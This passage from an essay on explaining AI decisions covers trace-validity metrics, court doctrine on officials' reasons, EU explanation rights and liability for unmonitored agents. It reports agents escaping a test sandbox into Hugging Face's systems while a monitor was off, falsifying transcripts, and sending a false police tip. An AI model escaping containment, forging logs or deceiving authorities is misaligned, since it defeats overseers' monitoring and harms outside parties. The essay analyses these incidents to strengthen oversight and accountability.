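By this standard, the supplier's advertisement reaches Level 1. Level 2 has two measures. The step validity rate is the average share of correct steps per trace, and the verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step is correct. If one trace has four correct steps out of four and another has three out of four, the step validity rate is (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.875, and the verified solution rate is 0.5. A single wrong step reduces a trace's score on the second measure to zero, even if a later step corrects the mistake.

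They recommend two further tests because correct steps may not have influenced the answer. The first is the familiar test of altering steps and measuring how often the answer changes as expected. The second stops the model after different amounts of reasoning and averages its accuracy across the stopping points, to see whether it needs less reasoning on easier problems. For example, accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80% at three stopping points would give a score of 60%.

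Each scheme includes something the other omits. The levels cover whether the reasoning is correct, which isn't one of Li and colleagues' four properties. But the levels don't account for the reader, so a trace could pass every test at Level 2 and still be useless to the person who has to use it to find a fault. Ranking the levels also encourages people to treat the highest as the goal for every purpose, when a buyer who can check the answer directly may need only Level 0.

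### Matching the account to the use

| Use | What matters most | What people can often do without |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a scientific result | Support from data and code that others can re-run, with failed runs listed | A faithful trace |
| Debugging | A faithful account of the cause, confirmed by changing it | An explanation that reads well |
| Detecting misconduct | Monitorability for the actual reviewer, and logs that the agent can't edit | A full account of the computation |
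| Contesting a decision | The reasons applied, in terms that the affected person can follow | Activations and raw traces |

A scientist can repeat a measurement without knowing what led the agent to it, but an engineer who has to repair the agent needs to know what actually caused its recommendation. If she suspects an error in the conversion from feet to metres, she should correct that step and check whether the recommendation changes.

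A system that misbehaves may also tamper with the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's monitor for reasoning traces wasn't running, and that OpenAI later estimated it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for.

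Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used. According to Henry, METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All of these changes were minor, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries. A log of network traffic kept by separate software would be harder for an agent to rewrite. Henry regrets that nobody seems to have examined the model's activations, though he accepts that the tools for reading such long episodes are still immature.

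### How courts judge an official's reasons

People have long had to contest officials' decisions without being able to inspect the officials' minds, and American courts mostly don't try to inspect them. In the leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), market agencies at the Kansas City Stockyards challenged an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that capped their fees. Their lawyers questioned the Secretary about how he had reached his decision and how closely he had studied the record. The Court held that the trial judge should not have allowed this. It reasoned that courts should not probe an administrator's mental processes, just as nobody may question a judge in that way about a ruling.

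Two years later, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) held that a court must judge an agency's order by the grounds on which the agency relied. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers convert shares they had bought while the company was reorganising. It based the refusal on principles it believed earlier courts had established. The Supreme Court found that those principles didn't support the refusal, and it declined to uphold the order on other grounds the Commission might have given but hadn't.

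The Commission then reached the same result, citing its own experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947. Something similar happens when an evidence-bound loop withdraws a recommendation and the assistant resubmits it with new support. The *Chenery* rule doesn't prevent this, but it requires the decision-maker to put the new grounds on record, where an opponent can attack them.

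Courts sometimes look beyond a stated reason when it seems false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court compared this reason with the record of how the decision was made, concluded that it seemed contrived, and sent the matter back to the agency. The judges found the mismatch in documents and the sequence of events, much as a tester might catch a citation added to justify an answer the model had already reached, without looking inside the model.

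*Chenery* applies to AI better than *Morgan* does. Officials may deliberate less freely if they expect lawyers to question them about it, and there is no similar reason to shield a pump assistant from questions. Asking the assistant about its mental processes would produce only another self-report, but a court could have an expert run it again with the makers' names removed. Both cases also assume that somebody has to give reasons. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* points out that American national security agencies have only limited duties to give reasons, and warns that AI tools in those agencies shift power from their lawyers to engineers.

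### Explaining automated decisions in Europe

European law gives people a more direct right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit company's automated assessment found her creditworthiness too low. The Court held that she could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her personal data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet that standard. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the credit company claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to the authority or court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

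The ruling therefore requires an explanation that she can understand and that accurately describes how the assessment reached its result, so a merely plausible letter wouldn't meet the standard. The company could test its explanation by changing her data and running the assessment again.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right, which covers decisions based on high-risk AI systems in fields such as hiring, education and credit. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

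Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of use that Article 86 covers and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its own date may not have moved. But the right applies only when a system counts as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical force before December 2027.

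### Should AI meet a stricter standard than people?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that some demands for explainable AI are too strict. People's decisions are opaque, often even to themselves, and we accept explanations in terms of beliefs and aims without asking for an account of the brain. Drawing on Dennett's intentional stance, they argued that algorithms should justify their decisions at the same level. On this view, the assistant can justify its choice by saying "pump B keeps its flow at 12 metres and pump A doesn't" if we would accept that explanation from an engineer.

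Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is justified in some kinds of situation, and discussed automated transport. Their view is attractive for self-driving cars. If a car brakes hard on an empty road, "it believed there was an obstacle" may be a fair explanation in Dennett's sense, but an engineer can't use it to repair the car. The same software may also be driving thousands of other cars, so its fault could be repeated in all of them, unlike one nervous driver's mistake.

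A company can also rerun an assistant with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an official, so it seems reasonable to require such tests for assistants. That doesn't mean every customer needs a diagram of the network.

Organisations are a closer comparison than individuals because large ones regularly produce decisions that no single person can follow. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, observes that governments have managed this kind of opacity since the eighteenth century by recruiting specialists and monitoring and auditing the work. That supports the case for treating AI like any other opaque institution. But he also expects language models to displace steps that people could previously survey. For example, if a council replaces a committee that keeps minutes with a model that doesn't, auditors lose the record they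 used to check.

### Who answers for an agent nobody can monitor?

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems people can't monitor undermine accountability, and that developers must not make systems more capable by making them harder to scrutinize. They cite the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

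How far this is true depends on the legal rule. A negligence claim generally has to show that a company failed to take reasonable precautions and that this failure caused the harm. Traces can help show both, because they can reveal what the company could have noticed and when. Criminal law usually requires a particular state of mind. Speakers at an October 2026 discussion reported by Keith (2026), in *Panel*, warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. One, the former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke, said that lawyers would pursue the company, not the model.

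A company can be held liable for what its agent does even if nobody can read the agent's reasoning. Courts could treat deploying an agent without working monitoring as negligence in itself, or legislators could make companies pay for the damage whatever precautions they took. Under either rule, the victim wouldn't need to prove what the agent was trying to do, but investigators would still need a reliable account of that to prevent another break-in.
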